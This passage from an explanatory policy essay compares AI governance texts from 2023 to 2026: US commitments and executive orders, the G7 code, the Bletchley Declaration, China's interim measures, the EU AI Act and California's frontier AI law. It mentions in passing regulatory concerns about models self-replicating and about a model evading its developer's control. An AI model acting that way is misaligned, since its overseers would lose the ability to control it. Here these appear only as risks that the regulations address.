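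The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so they covered nothing the public could use on the day of the announcement. Only the last commitment mentioned workers. In it, companies agreed to support education and training so that students and workers could "prosper from the benefits of AI". Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules.

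The G7, a group of large rich democracies, published a voluntary code for developers under Japan's presidency on 30 October, the day Biden signed his order. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has 11 actions, and parts of it are nearly identical to the American commitments. Both mention how systems can help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", and both note that such abilities can also be useful in defence. The passages on students and workers are also almost the same.

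The governments added nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". They also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code. In a separate statement welcoming the code, the G7 leaders said they needed to protect "the rule of law and democratic values".

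The EU's AI Act of 2024 later adopted some of this language. Its introductory passage on the risks of the most powerful models repeats the G7's phrase about a city and a community, and takes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley Declaration. Officials commonly borrow wording that other governments have already accepted, because it saves negotiation. The American, G7 and European lists are therefore not independent judgements of which risks matter most, and several of their items go back to a text that the White House agreed with seven companies.

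### What China and the United States could both sign

The Bletchley Declaration had to suit a much more varied group of governments. Britain circulated a draft in October and hoped to settle the wording a week before the summit. Fortune (2023) quoted the draft as warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI. The version that the UK government published refers to "serious, even catastrophic" harm and the "most significant" capabilities. Someone evidently preferred not to call the capabilities dangerous, though the published text kept the stronger word "catastrophic".

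The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They said the developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to explain how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They listed employment among the areas of daily life where AI was already in use and posed risks, but did not mention job losses. They agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and left each country to choose its own rules.

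Unlike the G7 code, the declaration does not mention democracy, which presumably made it easier for China and Saudi Arabia to sign. Any government could oppose weapons, hacking and loss of control without having to defend its political system, which may be one reason these risks dominated the international texts.

China's domestic rules show what concerned its government when it did not need other countries' agreement. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists seven issuing bodies on its title page, including the ministries of education and public security and the national broadcasting regulator. In Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first article gives the aims as promoting the technology's healthy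 development, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting citizens' rights.

China's interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing material that incites people to overthrow the political system. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* classifies the rules as content moderation. They are broader than censorship, because they also prohibit discrimination and protect personal data and intellectual property. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a company that built a dangerous model and used it privately, whereas Biden's order would have covered such a model as soon as the company planned to train it.

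Both governments cited national security, but Biden's order linked it to weapons and infrastructure, while the Chinese measures also covered what a chatbot might tell people about politics. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had raised China's approach at the Senate hearing and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies instead. Each side therefore hoped that AI would support its own political system, though the American order did not require companies' chatbots to do so.

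The EU's rules for general-purpose models were the most demanding of the group. Every developer has to document its models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

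The table compares how the six texts dealt with four of the concerns.

| Text | Force | Job displacement | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | False or harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Education and training | Testing | Testing for self-replication | Marking of AI-made images and sound |
| Cyberspace Administration of China and others, July 2023 | Binding | No specific rule | No specific rule on models' hacking abilities | No specific rule | Limits on political and other content |
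| White House order, October 2023 | Binding reports by companies | Studies and guidance | Test results, checks on foreign cloud customers | Test results on self-replication | Work on labelling |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Voluntary | Digital literacy | Testing | Testing for self-replication | Marking of AI content, testing for disinformation |
| Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, November 2023 | Political statement | Employment named only as an area where AI is used | Special concern | Named as a substantial risk | Named as a risk AI may amplify |
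| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Binding | No specific rule | Testing and reduction of risk | Testing and reduction of risk | Testing and reduction of risk |

Every text that mentioned job displacement addressed it more weakly than the other concerns. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for software that selects job applicants or manages staff, but they cover fair treatment rather than the number of jobs. Welfare and employment policy may be better suited to dealing with job losses than a law about AI models. That would be a good reason to leave job losses out of such a law, but only if other policies addressed them.

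### Repeal, renaming and enforcement, 2025–2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Biden had also presented his order as a way to lead the world in AI, and had told agencies to attract foreign experts and support research. Trump kept that goal but treated many of the safeguards as obstacles to it. Because Biden had acted without a new law, Trump could undo the reporting duties by executive order.

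In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had said when he announced the institute that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Since the change of name, it has still studied some effects on society, including persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. It is still not a regulator, so its work depends largely on companies' cooperation.

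The EU, by contrast, moved from writing rules to enforcing them. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for hiring software and other high-risk uses had not yet taken effect in the autumn of 2026.

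American states also adopted some of the Biden policies that Trump had dropped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control, which resemble Biden's three examples. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

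The federal government returned to voluntary commitments in September 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had been in the first group of companies to make the July 2023 commitments, but Nvidia and xAI had not. The new accord is more specific about auditing than the 2023 commitments but no easier to enforce in court. In 2023 the companies had said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and federal regulation still did not.
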